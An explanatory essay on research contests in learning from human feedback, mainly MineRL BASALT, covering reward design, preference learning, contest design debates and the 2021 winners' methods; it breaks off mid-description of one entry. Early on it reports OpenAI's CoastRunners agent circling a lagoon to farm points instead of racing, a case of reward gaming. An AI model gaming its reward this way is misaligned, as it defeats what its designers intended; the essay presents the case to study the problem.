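# What Research Competitions on Learning from Human Feedback Teach the Field

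## What the contests are and what a contest can teach

In a research competition, an organiser publishes a problem, outside teams submit programs that attempt it, and the organiser ranks the programs using a common test. Several contests since 2021 have concerned learning from human feedback, which means training an AI system on information people give about what they want, such as recordings, comparisons or ratings, instead of on a goal that a programmer has written as a formula. The best documented are the two editions of MineRL BASALT, the Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks. They used the building game Minecraft and ran in 2021 and 2022 at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference held every year.

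### Why a reward is hard to write down

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself so that actions with high rewards become more frequent. Somebody has to write the rule that produces the reward. This is easy enough in chess, where a win can earn one and a loss zero.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gives the usual example of a rule going wrong. The company trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat racing game. Players think the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would track good racing closely enough. The trained agent ended up steering its boat in a large circle in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the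 same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but the agent still scored about 20 percent more, on average, than human players.

The AI laboratory DeepMind (2020) classed the targets as a shaping reward, meaning points for steps towards a goal, which make learning easier but can change which strategy scores highest. The obvious fix for a boat race is to reward crossing the finish line, but other tasks have no equivalent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg, where the reward would have to be some function of the robot's sensor readings and nobody knows quite which. The proposal for the first BASALT contest, *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and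 colleagues, 2021), traces the underlying problem to training that treats the reward as the definition of good behaviour in every possible situation, when it is only evidence, possibly flawed, of what the designer had in mind.

### Learning from people instead

A demonstration is a recording of a person doing the task. For a Minecraft waterfall, the recording is a video of somebody climbing a mountain, emptying a bucket of water and stepping back for the view, plus a log of every key press and mouse movement. The simplest way to use such recordings is behavioural cloning, which trains a neural network to predict from each frame what the person did next, and then lets the network play.

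The BASALT organisers gave entrants a cloned agent as a starting point. Shah and colleagues report that on the waterfall task, this agent went near waterfalls but usually did not make one. People in the recordings spend most of their time getting around the mountains and only an instant pouring water, so an agent can predict nearly every frame well and still miss the one action the task requires.

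Comparisons ask for less skill. In a preference comparison a person looks at two attempts and picks the better one, which is possible even for behaviour the person could never perform. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and used the choices to train a reward model, a network that scores behaviour. Write R(A) for the total score the model gives to clip A, and R(B) for clip B. The model's predicted chance that a person prefers A is then

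P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

If two clips have equal total scores, the model predicts an even chance that a person will prefer either one, and a lead of one point raises the chance to about 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible (chess ratings use the same idea). Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains the agent on the model's scores. The agent produces new clips, people compare some of them, and the cycle repeats. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, and people had to judge less than 1 percent of what the agents did.

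A reward model can also learn from other kinds of feedback. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) covers ratings, such as a viewer giving a waterfall seven out of ten, and corrections. The reward model learns to predict the ratings as numbers, while corrections are treated as comparisons. A demonstration can also become a comparison, if one assumes that the expert's recording is better than one of an agent acting at random.

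Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines comparisons, a reward model and reinforcement learning, and is best known from chatbots. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method for chatbots into three steps: training a language model to follow users' questions, collecting people's preferences between answers and fitting a reward model to them, and optimising the language model against that reward model. RLHF is now one of several stages in training a chatbot. Learning from human feedback is a wider term that also covers agents trained only by behavioural cloning, which uses no reward model.

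### How a research competition runs

Most machine-learning contests follow roughly the same course. The organisers define a task and release training data, rules and usually a baseline, a simple working entry that newcomers can copy and modify. Teams work for weeks or months and submit as they go, while a public leaderboard ranks their submissions. Final places depend on something entrants cannot see, typically a private test set. This guards against leaderboard overfitting, in which a team that submits often enough tunes its entry to the visible test without making it better at the task. Afterwards the organisers check the leading entries for rule-breaking, pay the prizes and publish a write-up.

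BASALT's first edition accepted entries from 7 July to 15 October 2021. AIcrowd, the platform that hosted it, offered 40 to 80 demonstrations of each task along with the cloned baselines. The rules capped training for all four tasks together at four days of computing and ten hours of live human feedback. Site visitors and entrants supplied the comparisons for the public leaderboard, while paid contractors with no stake in the outcome supplied the ones that decided the prizes. The prizes totalled $11,000, with $5,000 for first place. The organisers estimated that the contractors' judging cost about $100 per submission, so they saved it for the end. They also reran the leading teams' training code to check that it produced agents like the ones submitted, and invited the top three teams to co-author the report.

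*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 300 people registered and ten teams submitted agents for every task.

The 2022 edition kept this format with some changes. Entrants could start from large networks that OpenAI had already trained to play Minecraft. Under the rules in AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2022*, an organiser graded one recording of each submission from 1 to 5 for the public leaderboard, but this grade did not affect the final result. AIcrowd's *Welcome to NeurIPS 2022* also announced a much larger prize of $100,000 for human-level play on at least three of the four tasks. Play counted as human-level if judges preferred the agent's video to a human demonstration at least half the time, and no agent reached that level.

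### What BASALT asked for

Each task consisted of a short description in English and a Minecraft world to act in, with no reward function. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, reproduce the 2022 wording, which comes down to this:

- Find a cave. The agent starts on a plain, has three minutes, may not dig down from the surface, and ends the game once it is inside a cave.
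- Make a waterfall and photograph it. The agent starts in the mountains with a water bucket and has five minutes to build a beautiful waterfall and move to a spot with a scenic view of it.
- Pen some animals. Within five minutes the agent must fence in at least two animals of one kind next to a village house, with a gate, no other species inside, and no harm to the village.
- Build a village house. The agent has twelve minutes to put up a house in the style of its neighbours, in a sensible place, again without damage, and then to look slowly around so that the walls and roof are visible.

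Minecraft has no camera, so the photograph is whatever the agent sees when it ends the game. In 2021, the agent signalled the end by throwing a snowball.

A human judge who had read the task description watched videos of two agents in the same world and picked the one that did better. TrueSkill, a rating system that estimates each entrant's skill from pairwise matches, turned thousands of these choices into scores.

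Entrants could use almost any method, including hand-written rules such as the hard-coded movement that the 2022 rules mention. The one thing they could not use, in training or in the final test, was hidden data from the simulator, such as the distance to the nearest tree or the list of blocks around the agent. The reason was that a machine in the real world has no such data. On the forum LessWrong, under the post *BASALT*, someone asked whether a team could have the game engine generate pictures of trees and train a tree detector on them, and an organiser said no.

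The ban strongly affects what the tasks measure. A programmer who knew the position of every block and animal could plausibly write a test for a closed pen with two sheep in it. Writing that test from pixels is much harder. But no amount of block data would settle whether a waterfall is beautiful or a house suits its village. Rewards for these tasks are therefore hard to write partly because of perception and partly because of taste, and an entry could get much better at perception while its builders learned very little about how to convey taste to a machine.

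### What a contest can yield

The most obvious product of a contest is a method that other people could run, such as a training algorithm or a way of preparing demonstrations. BASALT required entrants to publish their code, so its methods were at least available to anyone.

A ranking records which entries did better on a particular test. A high place is evidence for the whole entry, but it rarely shows which part made it succeed. Shah and colleagues acknowledge a further limit of BASALT's rankings in their retrospective. Judges only compared entries with one another, so the scores have no meaning outside that group, and scores from 2021 and 2022 are hard to compare.

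A contest can also produce findings about the task or how it is evaluated, which can hold whoever wins. The 2022 organisers reserved $5,000 for research contributions, and AIcrowd's *Community Contribution Prize [MineRL BASALT Competition]* lists examples of what they hoped to fund. A team might show that human corrections do not help, find a rule that predicts how much human data a given level of performance needs, or offer guidelines on which type of feedback to use at which point in training. Other findings concern the contest's own evaluation. In 2021 the public leaderboard was based on too few comparisons, and its order turned out completely different from the final one.

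The most visible lasting products of a contest are shared data and tools. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) provides 13,928 videos of people doing the four tasks, 361 hours in all, with the matching key presses and mouse movements. It also includes 3,049 human comparisons among 17 players (13 teams' agents, two simple reference agents and two human experts) and the software for running more such comparisons. How much of this depended on the contest is debatable. Most of the videos came from contractors paid $20 an hour, and a funder could have bought them without a contest. The comparisons did need competing entries, which the contest supplied.

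Finally, a contest can train people. The organisers of the 2021 contest gave $500 computing grants to 26 of the 27 applicants who said they lacked resources. Shah and colleagues also mention thank-you messages from participants whom the contest had encouraged to learn programming and machine learning. These messages are weak evidence, and a record of what entrants went on to do would be far better.

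### How far a result travels

Transfer is the use of any of these products outside the contest. It can happen at four distances.

1. New instances of the same task: a pen in a Minecraft village that the agent never met in training.
2. New tasks in the same setting: Minecraft again, but now the request is for a bridge.
3. New settings: another game, a robot or a chatbot.
4. Practical use: a system that people rely on for something other than research.

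BASALT directly tested transfer to new instances of a task, since judges watched agents in worlds held back from training. It barely tested transfer to new tasks, because entrants knew all four tasks in advance, submitted a separate agent for each, and could write different training code for each. The organisers hoped that counting all four tasks towards the final score would discourage hard-coding, but the contest did not require any single method to handle an unfamiliar task.

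A method can transfer to a new task even if it has to be retrained. If a team can record demonstrations of bridge-building, run the same code on them and get an agent that builds decent bridges, the method has transferred. A script that places fence posts in a rectangle may work in every Minecraft village, but a programmer would have to start again to make one that builds bridges. Such a script is an example of task-specific engineering, which is work that raises the score on the contest's own tasks but that somebody would have to redo for any other task.

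Learning from comparisons transferred over longer distances without any contest. Christiano and colleagues tested it on Atari games and simulated robots in 2017. Lambert traces its later use in language models, first for summarising text and following instructions, and then in ChatGPT. People reused the procedure each time, but gathered new comparisons and trained new reward models.

A single contest can produce data, findings and skills that differ in how widely they apply, in no fixed order. Recordings of Minecraft play might help with dozens of Minecraft tasks and nothing else. A finding about leaderboards that rest on too few comparisons could apply to a contest on any subject, and an entrant who learned to program for BASALT may now be using that skill in a job unrelated to games.

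## Three views of what contests produce

People who run contests, enter them or criticise them disagree about which of these products matter. Some think a well-run contest shows which methods work, both on its own task and elsewhere. Others think it mostly rewards whoever fits a program most closely to the task. A third group cares little who wins and values the recordings, software and newly trained people that remain afterwards. Some people hold more than one of these views. Rohin Shah, who led the first BASALT contest, argued in his *Alignment Newsletter* in 2021 that the contest would test methods better than older benchmarks did and that it was a good way for beginners to get into research.

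### The case that contests produce general knowledge

This case starts from a way of organising research much older than BASALT. The computational linguist Mark Liberman called it the common task framework, and the statistician David Donoho (2017) gave it a central place in *50 Years of Data Science*. It has three parts. A public dataset pairs each observation with its correct label. Enrolled competitors use that data to find a rule that predicts the label. A referee keeps a second dataset secret, runs every rule on it and reports the accuracy automatically.

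Speech recognition is the classic example. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, organised its speech programmes along these lines from the 1980s. Laboratories trained their recognisers on shared recordings, then transcribed new ones for a referee, who counted the mistakes. The usual measure is the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of words the program got wrong, D the number it missed, I the number it added, and N the number of words spoken. If somebody says "transfer fifty dollars to savings" and the program writes "transfer fifteen dollars savings", it has got one word wrong and missed another, out of five, so its error rate is 40 percent. A laboratory can't improve that number by choosing an easier test or by describing its system well.

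Donoho calls this arrangement the "crucial but unappreciated" method behind the success of predictive modelling. He writes that, combined with a research culture focused on prediction, it is the "secret sauce" of machine learning. His claim is about whole fields over many years. A single winning entry may be a collection of tricks, but when everyone works on the same data and sees the same scores, other groups can adopt the tricks that help and drop the rest.

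BASALT used two of Donoho's ingredients but replaced the automatic referee with people, because the contest was meant to study tasks that lack a reward function. As Shah pointed out, any program that could score those tasks automatically could also serve as a reward function.

Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) make a newer argument, about language models and other generative AI, in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*. They all work or have worked at Kaggle, a contest platform that Google owns, so they have a stake in the conclusion. They begin with the traditional test of a machine-learning model, which draws training and test examples at random from one pool. Any pattern that held in training also holds in the test, so the test score is a fair estimate of how the model will do on more examples from that pool.

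Sculley and colleagues think people want a language model to handle problems unlike any it has seen. A fixed set of questions can't measure this for long, because language models train on enormous amounts of internet text, and many hard problems are easy to answer once the solution has been seen. Every major model the Kaggle group had tested had detailed knowledge of the contents of Kaggle's standard test datasets. A high score on a test may therefore reflect either expertise or earlier exposure to the test.

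Sculley and colleagues call the general problem leakage, meaning anything in the construction of a test that lets a model use information it should not have. Their strict rule of thumb is that researchers should count a test as leaked as soon as anybody puts it online or sends it over a network to a model. Under this rule, no published, fixed benchmark can be both easy for others to rerun and safe to trust, and the group would give up easy reruns to keep tests trustworthy.

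A contest gets round the difficulty because everybody takes the test at the same time, while it is still new. The best designs use answers that do not yet exist when entrants submit:

- In CAFA 5, a contest on predicting what proteins do, 1,625 teams made predictions about proteins whose functions no laboratory had yet determined. The organisers scored them months later, using the functions that biologists had published in the meantime.
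- For the AI Mathematical Olympiad, an international team of mathematicians wrote new problems.
- The Konwinski Prize, for programs that fix software, freezes the submitted models for three months and then tests them on problems that programmers reported during those months.

The number of entrants matters too. If one laboratory reports that a training trick helps, the apparent gain may come from luck or from comparison with a rival method that nobody tuned. If dozens of teams try the trick separately on the same hidden data, the finding has already been replicated by the time it is reported. Sculley and colleagues describe this as "a form of real-time reproduction of results".

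They also answer the worry that a deadline cuts good work short. Whenever Kaggle has combined a contest's top submissions into one predictor, the combination has done little or no better than the best submission, which suggests to them that the entrants had already extracted nearly everything the data could give. They cite the OpenVaccine contest as an example of solutions that work beyond a contest's own data. Entrants had to predict how fast molecules of messenger RNA, the material in some vaccines, break down. Within four weeks they had improved on the best earlier predictions by 25 percent, and their solutions still worked when the hosts tested them on RNA sequences much longer than any in the contest's data.

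Sculley and colleagues concede that little of this knowledge gets collected. Medical researchers routinely pool many trials into one analysis, but machine learning researchers almost never do this with contests. Sculley and colleagues want journals and conferences to reward such work. So their claim is partly about what contests could teach if someone collected the findings.

### Why the BASALT organisers distrusted older benchmarks

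Shah and colleagues expected their contest to produce general knowledge because they thought the existing tests of learning from human feedback were misleading. They thought a method's success in Minecraft would prove more than success on those tests.

Those tests mostly used Atari games and simulated robots, which come with a reward function. Researchers hid the reward from the agent, trained it on human feedback instead, and then measured how much of the hidden reward it earned. But the environment itself may reveal the goal. In Pong, a player either hits the ball back or loses the point. In many Atari games, an agent that fails to do what winning requires gets stuck or dies, so even agents that receive no reward and act purely out of curiosity (seeking whatever they cannot yet predict) tend to score well.

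The organisers' best example is an experiment with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that is supposed to hop forwards. The experiment used an imitation method called GAIL, in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the agent's behaviour from an expert's. The agent earns reward when the discriminator mistakes its behaviour for the expert's. The experimenters set the discriminator to a constant value, so the agent got the same reward at every moment, log 2 or about 0.69, whatever it did. The agent still learned not to fall, because a fall ends the episode and stops the reward.

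This agent scored 1,000 on the true reward, about a third of an expert's score. The standard Hopper reward includes one point for every time step the robot stays upright, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so a robot can earn 1,000 points by standing still. Somebody who tested a new feedback method on Hopper and saw that score might well credit the method for a result that the rule about falling had produced.

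There are fewer hints about the intended task in an open world like Minecraft. Surviving for five minutes in the mountains does not bring an agent any closer to a waterfall, since players there might equally want to mine, farm or build a castle.

Shah also objects to how researchers tune their methods. Every learning method has settings that the researcher picks, such as how large a step to take at each update. In Atari, a researcher can try fifty combinations, look up the true reward for each and publish the best. Someone with a real task and no reward function can't do this, so the published result overstates how well the method would work for them. Shah compares this to claims that language models learned a task from a handful of examples, when researchers had used a large set of examples to choose the wording of the prompt. BASALT has no true reward to look up, so an entrant who wants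 to know which of fifty agents is best has to ask a person or watch the videos.

The same goes for demonstrations. Researchers often save money by recording a trained agent instead of a human, but this can change the results. Shah's newsletter summarises a large comparison of imitation methods in which the best training objective for machine-made demonstrations was not the best for human ones. One difference is that people pause to think, unlike an agent trained on a reward. In BASALT, researchers could not easily produce machine-made demonstrations because no existing agent could do the tasks.

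The organisers, Shah and colleagues, expected good performance to require using and improving methods of learning from human feedback, and they thought the winning entries would use the demonstrations. They saw the four tasks as a beginning, with later contests setting harder ones until agents could join a public Minecraft server, follow arbitrary instructions in English, help with whatever the players were building and respect the server's customs.

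### The case that contests reward task-specific engineering

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber made the opposing case in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994), which discussed the Loebner Prize, a contest for programs that converse by text. In the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge types messages to a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. In November 1991 the Computer Museum in Boston hosted what the organisers billed as the first real attempt at the test, and Shieber was one of the referees.

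The prize committee knew that no program of the time had a chance of passing, so it made the test easier. Each conversation had to stay on one topic, which the entrant chose, and the judges had to talk naturally, without "trickery or guile". Ten judges ranked six programs and two people from least to most human, then drew a line where they thought the programs stopped and the people began.

Joseph Weintraub's program won, and five of the ten judges rated it as human. Its techniques were similar to those of ELIZA, a program from 1965. It reacted to trigger words, or swapped the pronouns in the judge's own sentence and returned it as a question. The results were often gibberish, but Weintraub had chosen "whimsical conversation" as his topic, so judges could easily mistake gibberish for whimsy. Shieber asked him afterwards how he would have exposed his own program. Weintraub first suggested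 typing in nonsense to see whether the program repeated it later, then suggested a second test, but the same contest rule prohibited both.

Shieber thought Weintraub had found a loophole, used it elegantly and "heartily deserved to win". He blamed the idea of the contest, and explained why with a story. In 1492, the age of Leonardo da Vinci, a committee sets up a yearly prize for human-powered flight, awarded to whoever gets highest. A clever man with springs on his shoes wins the first round. The next round is a year away, which is too soon to invent the wing, so everybody builds bigger springs. After twenty-five years, the head of the committee announces that human flight has made little progress.

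The ending mocked the Loebner Prize's organiser, who had said much the same about conversation programs since ELIZA. In the story, Leonardo has spent the time studying anatomy and the flight of birds. This work would eventually matter a great deal for flight, but it would not have helped anyone get higher at the next contest. Shieber therefore thinks a contest of this kind does harm both by drawing effort towards springs and by giving outsiders a false impression of the state of the science.

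Shieber thought better rules would not have helped, because organisers face a dilemma. If they leave the task as open as real conversation, every entry fails and the simplest trick wins, but if they narrow it until entries can succeed, the quickest way to gain points is to exploit the peculiarities of the narrow version. His evidence was the DARPA-sponsored Message Understanding Conferences, one of the standard showcases for common tasks, where programs had to process written text. Although experts had spent years designing the tests, over several conferences the entrants moved towards less sophisticated language processing, such as spotting keywords and matching templates.

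Shieber did think one contest had worked. In 1959 the industrialist Henry Kremer offered £5,000 for the first human-powered aircraft to fly a half-mile figure of eight, and in 1977 the *Gossamer Condor* won it. Nobody had been working on such aircraft when Kremer put up the money, and the task lay just beyond what existing technology could do. But the necessary science, from aerodynamics to physiology, was already in place, and the winners needed no new basic discovery, so even this success was one of engineering. For artificial intelligence, Shieber proposed a prize like the Nobel, which a committee would award for promising work after reading it.

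Sculley and colleagues describe a more recent Kaggle contest to find artificial signals, of the sort an alien civilisation might send, in radio telescope data. The hosts had processed the files one class at a time and forgotten to reset the timestamps, so entrants could tell which files held a signal from when they were saved. A subtler flaw was that the hosts had generated the artificial signals with less numerical precision than the real background. This left a minute difference in the averages, which entrants could use to separate the two without understanding radio signals.

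Sculley and colleagues tell such stories to show how careful organisers must be, and they argue that a crowd of entrants finds and reports a leak faster than anyone else would. A sceptic would point to their other claim, that teams will exploit, knowingly or not, anything that gives them an advantage on the leaderboard.

The worry applies to BASALT because entrants knew the tasks from the start and needed to impress people who would see only videos. Shah and colleagues admitted in their proposal that these judges might give weight to features that aren't very important. They did not regard this as a major problem, since entrants should aim at the judges' opinions rather than the organisers', an argument Weintraub could also have made.

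### A prediction about heuristics

This disagreement was sharpest in the online forum discussion that followed the contest's announcement in 2021. One critic became somewhat less enthusiastic after learning that entrants could write their own reward functions and heuristics (rules that a programmer writes for the agent to follow, such as pouring out its bucket once it has climbed high enough). The critic would have preferred a contest in which designers did not know the task in advance, so that the agent had to learn it entirely from demonstrations or a description.

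An organiser replied that designers of real systems know the task in advance, so a ban on using that knowledge would make the contest less realistic. The organiser also said that the freedom to use it was the point of the exercise. If people who worry about AI safety are right that reward functions are hard to write, they should be able to name tasks for which nobody can write a good one, even with full permission to try.

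The organisers were less sure about heuristics. Perhaps the four tasks were simple enough for hand-written rules to solve, although such rules would fail on most real-world tasks. The organisers still predicted that heuristics would not suffice either. They allowed that somebody might succeed by putting a great deal of effort into the rules, but said it would then have been quicker to build a system that learned from demonstrations.

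The critic was not persuaded. It seemed possible to program an agent to make a waterfall without any machine learning, though with massive work, and such a solution would not scale to harder tasks. The critic would not have minded the loose rules if the task had been to follow arbitrary instructions in English. The organiser agreed that a scripted solution was possible, and said the team had already considered how they might script the tasks and had dropped a couple of candidates for that reason.

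The contest itself could test the organiser's remark as a prediction. The prediction is wrong if entries that rely on hand-written rules finish at or near the top, and if writing those rules took less work than building a learning system of similar quality would have. Finishing places are public, but the hours spent are harder to find, and without them a defender can always say that the rules must have taken too much work. One also has to look at individual tasks and parts of entries, because a team can script the fence-building and learn the rest. AIcrowd (2021) lists a talk by KAIROS, one of the leading teams, on solving the tasks with "human feedback and knowledge engineering", so the outcome was at least not a clear win for learning alone.

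### The case that data, tools and people are what last

Both arguments so far are about entries. Others would say we should look at the datasets instead, because somebody always wins and the winner's code is often obsolete within a year or two, whereas a good dataset can stay useful to people who never heard of the contest.

BASALT itself reused parts of an earlier Minecraft contest, MineRL Diamond, and those parts would have been available whoever had won it. Shah and colleagues took over Diamond's system for recording human players, its software framework and its procedure for submitting and checking entries. Entrants could also use Diamond's environments for quick trials. Because the tasks in those environments had known reward functions, a team could simulate the human judge with a program that preferred whichever clip had earned more reward, and find bugs in its training code before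 paying people for their judgments.

After two years of BASALT, the organisers, Milani and colleagues, presented their collection of recordings and judgements as a formal benchmark for people who want to develop or compare algorithms, as had been planned. In the 2021 forum discussion, an organiser was more excited in the long run about the benchmark than about the contest, partly because the two reward different behaviour. A contestant can win prize money with a script, but a researcher would only be embarrassed to publish a paper about beating the benchmark with special-case rules. On this reasoning, the pressure towards task-specific engineering comes from the contest and weakens once it ends, while the data remains.

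The argument that contests draw people into a field is just as old. Kremer's prize brought several teams into a field that had been empty. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, recommended $70,000 for BASALT, with the stated aim of getting more researchers interested in learning from human feedback and in using it efficiently and in complex environments. A funder with that aim could be satisfied even if researchers learned nothing from the winning entry, as long as enough of the losing entrants stayed in the field.

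Shah made a similar pitch to the readers of his newsletter, telling them that the benchmark was new enough for existing ideas to bring easy gains, and that a beginner could train the basic cloned agent for a task in a couple of hours on a single graphics processor. Contests can also get people talking to one another, judging by Kaggle's numbers. Sculley and colleagues report that the median featured contest on the platform drew 1,400 forum messages in one year they counted, and that entrants often care more about recognition for sharing a useful idea than about the prize.

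Finally, organisers can learn about testing from a contest. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who chaired the Loebner Prize committee, told Shieber that the prize would not reveal much about artificial intelligence for a long time but might meanwhile reveal something about social psychology. Half of the judges had, after all, taken a very crude program for a person. Shieber answered that psychologists already had a large literature on how people behave when they talk through computers, and that nobody had designed the prize as a controlled experiment. His objection is a fair challenge to the whole position. Almost any contest has some by-product, which counts in the contest's favour only if somebody has used it and it is better or cheaper than what the same money would have bought directly.

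### Where the views come apart

Evidence can address much of the dispute, and one can start by examining which parts of the winning entries account for their high places. If the parts that learned from people do, the organisers' expectation was sound, and if the scripts do, Shieber's springs are a better description. Either result is compatible with the view that contests are valuable for their data.

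Analyzing the winning entries is informative only if they were the best ones. A different or larger group of judges might have ranked BASALT's entries differently. If so, even a win by a pure learning method would be little evidence about learning methods, though researchers might still learn a good deal from the result about how to run a human evaluation.

Automatic scoring avoids disagreements between judges, but entries may still overfit the leaderboard. Researchers can check by collecting new data of the same kind and rerunning the old entries on it. Donoho's and Kaggle's argument requires the better entries to stay ahead, at least roughly. If the ranking does not hold, the original scores reflected something specific to the test set.

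The three camps would also look for different things in what people outside a contest took from it: a method that works on a task its inventors never considered, an absence of any such method, or a dataset with many users. Older contests such as the DARPA challenges and RoboCup are useful because enough time has passed to check. But it is hard to tell what a contest caused from what would have happened anyway, since contests are often held in fields that were already about to advance.

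The last disagreement is about whether organisers can do anything about it. Shieber thought that adjusting the Loebner Prize's rules was pointless. Sculley and colleagues think that the right structure, with new tasks and hidden data, solves most of the problem. BASALT's critic wanted to keep the tasks secret until the agents had to perform them. This would make scripts nearly useless, but it might also have left nobody in 2021 with much hope of success.

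## What won the Minecraft contests of 2021 and 2022

Teams that combined trained neural networks with hand-written rules won both contests. In 2021, two entries that had learned nearly everything from demonstrations finished just behind the winner. In 2022, the winner had a large lead, even though every team could by then start from a network that already navigated Minecraft fairly well.

The organisers put the four tasks on one scale before averaging them. For each task they took an entry's TrueSkill score x, subtracted the group's mean μ and divided by the group's standard deviation σ, or by 1 if σ was smaller than that:

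normalised score = (x − μ) / max(σ, 1)

Zero therefore means average for that year's group. The floor of 1 matters when everybody does about equally badly on a task, because dividing by a tiny σ would turn trivial differences into big ones. Shah and colleagues report these scores for the top four teams of 2021 and for the cloned agent that the organisers handed out as a baseline:

| Entry | Average | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House |
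|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | 0.67 | −0.23 | 2.81 | 0.15 | −0.06 |
| Obsidian | 0.61 | 1.07 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| NotYourRL | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| mina | 0.05 | 0.80 | −0.71 | −0.08 | 0.18 |
| Cloned baseline | −0.21 | −0.26 | −0.43 | −0.04 | −0.12 |

KAIROS came first because of its score on the waterfall task. It would have come fourth on the average of the other three tasks, and it was hardly better than the baseline at finding caves. No team made much progress on the house task. The top three scores were close enough that a second round of judging might have changed their order.

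### How KAIROS made its waterfall

The four members of KAIROS worked at the US Army's research laboratory and two American universities. Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2022) explain in *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* that they first tried training a network to do each task from start to finish. Cloning the few dozen recordings per task produced weak agents. GAIL, the imitation method from the Hopper experiment, was impractical with image inputs and so little computing time. So the team split each task into steps, trained networks for the steps that could be learned from the data, and coded the rest by hand.

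One network was a classifier that identified what was in the agent's current view, an image of only 64 by 64 pixels. To train it, people labelled 81,888 frames with tags such as "inside a cave", "at the top of a mountain", "animals in view" and "open space", meaning a flat area of about six blocks by six. More than half the labels were "nothing relevant", and only 1.3 percent were "inside a cave". A classifier can score well on such data without ever identifying a cave, so the team sampled rare labels more often during training. Each label's weight was one minus its share of the data, or about 0.46 for "nothing relevant" and 0.99 for "inside a cave".

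A second network handled walking. The team deleted every action except movement from the recordings, then trained the network on them by behavioural cloning, so it learned only how people get around on each task.

The agent also needed a rough estimate of its position for tasks such as returning to sheep it had passed. The rules prohibited reading the position from the simulator, so KAIROS estimated it from the agent's key presses. A Minecraft player walks at 4.317 metres per second and the game runs at 20 frames per second, so each frame of walking adds about 0.216 metres in the direction the agent is facing. The estimate drifts whenever the agent is stuck against a wall, because the keys are down but the agent isn't moving.

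A state machine connected these parts. This is a list of steps, written by a programmer, with a condition for moving from each step to the next. For the waterfall it went as follows:

1. Walk around, using the learned navigation, until the classifier reports the top of a mountain.
2. Place some extra blocks, so that the water will fall from higher up.
3. Look down and empty the bucket.
4. Walk forward, away from the water.
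5. Turn round and throw the snowball that ends the game.

To build the pen and the house, the agent looked for open space and then repeated one human demonstrator's key presses in order.

KAIROS used a lot of human input, but most of it concerned what things look like. For example, the label for a good view of a waterfall meant only that water was in view. A programmer wrote into the steps the idea that a tall waterfall is nicer and that one should step back before taking a picture of it. The networks learned perception and movement from people, while the programmers conveyed what people wanted in the usual way, by writing code.

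### Taking the winner apart

Goecks and colleagues also tested how much the different parts contributed. They made videos of four kinds of player:

- the hybrid, which was their contest entry;
- an "engineered" agent, identical except that it moved about at random instead of using the learned navigation;
- a cloned agent, trained only on the demonstrations, with no classifier and no scripts;
- a human, taken from the contest's recordings.

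Seven judges filled in 268 forms. Each form showed two videos of the same task and asked which player did it best, which was faster and which seemed more human. These are the TrueSkill scores for doing the task best, without the normalisation that the contest used:

| Task | Cloned | Engineered | Hybrid | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 24.3 | 24.3 | 25.1 | 32.9 |
| Waterfall | 15.2 | 23.2 | 26.5 | 24.4 |
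| Pen | 21.9 | 23.6 | 26.5 | 33.9 |
| House | 19.8 | 25.8 | 23.8 | 39.1 |
| All tasks | 20.3 | 24.2 | 25.5 | 32.6 |

Overall, the hybrid beat the cloned agent by about five points and the engineered agent by just over one. So most of the gain over cloning came from the scripts, the classifier and the position estimate, which the hybrid and the engineered agent shared. Learned navigation seems to have helped with the pen and the waterfall. On the house, the engineered agent beat the hybrid by two points. That may be chance, since each of those two scores has an uncertainty of about 1.6 points, or it may be because an agent that starts in or beside a village doesn't need much skill to find a building site.

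The name "Engineered" is slightly misleading, because that agent still relied on the classifier and its 82,000 labels. None of the four players used scripts without a trained classifier, so we can't tell from the comparison how far hand-written rules would have got alone.

At waterfalls, judges who saw the hybrid and the human recordings side by side preferred the hybrid 70 percent of the time. This is limited evidence that the hybrid outperforms people, because the 268 forms were spread over four tasks and six possible pairings, which leaves about eleven forms for each pairing on each task. Goecks and colleagues also point out that the people in the recordings were not always able or willing to do the task as described.

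Somewhat surprisingly, the judges gave the cloned agent a human-likeness score of 20.1, well below the hybrid's 26.9, even though the cloned agent had learned only from people. Goecks and colleagues attribute this to a script that got the hybrid out of the water whenever it fell in, which the cloned agent lacked. KAIROS also won the contest's separate prize for the most human-like behaviour, so a programmed rule for getting out of water can apparently make an agent look more human.

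### Two entries that learned from demonstrations

Obsidian came within 0.06 of KAIROS using only the demonstrations that every team received. Its method, Inverse Q-Learning (IQ-Learn), infers a reward from the way people behave. It learns a Q-function, which estimates the total reward an agent can expect if it takes a certain action now and plays well afterwards. An agent can act on the Q-function directly by favouring the actions with the highest values. The Q-function also gives the reward for each step, which is the value of taking that step minus the slightly discounted value of the situation it leads to. For example, if emptying the bucket is worth 10 and standing beside the new waterfall is worth 7, the reward for emptying the bucket is 3, ignoring the discount.

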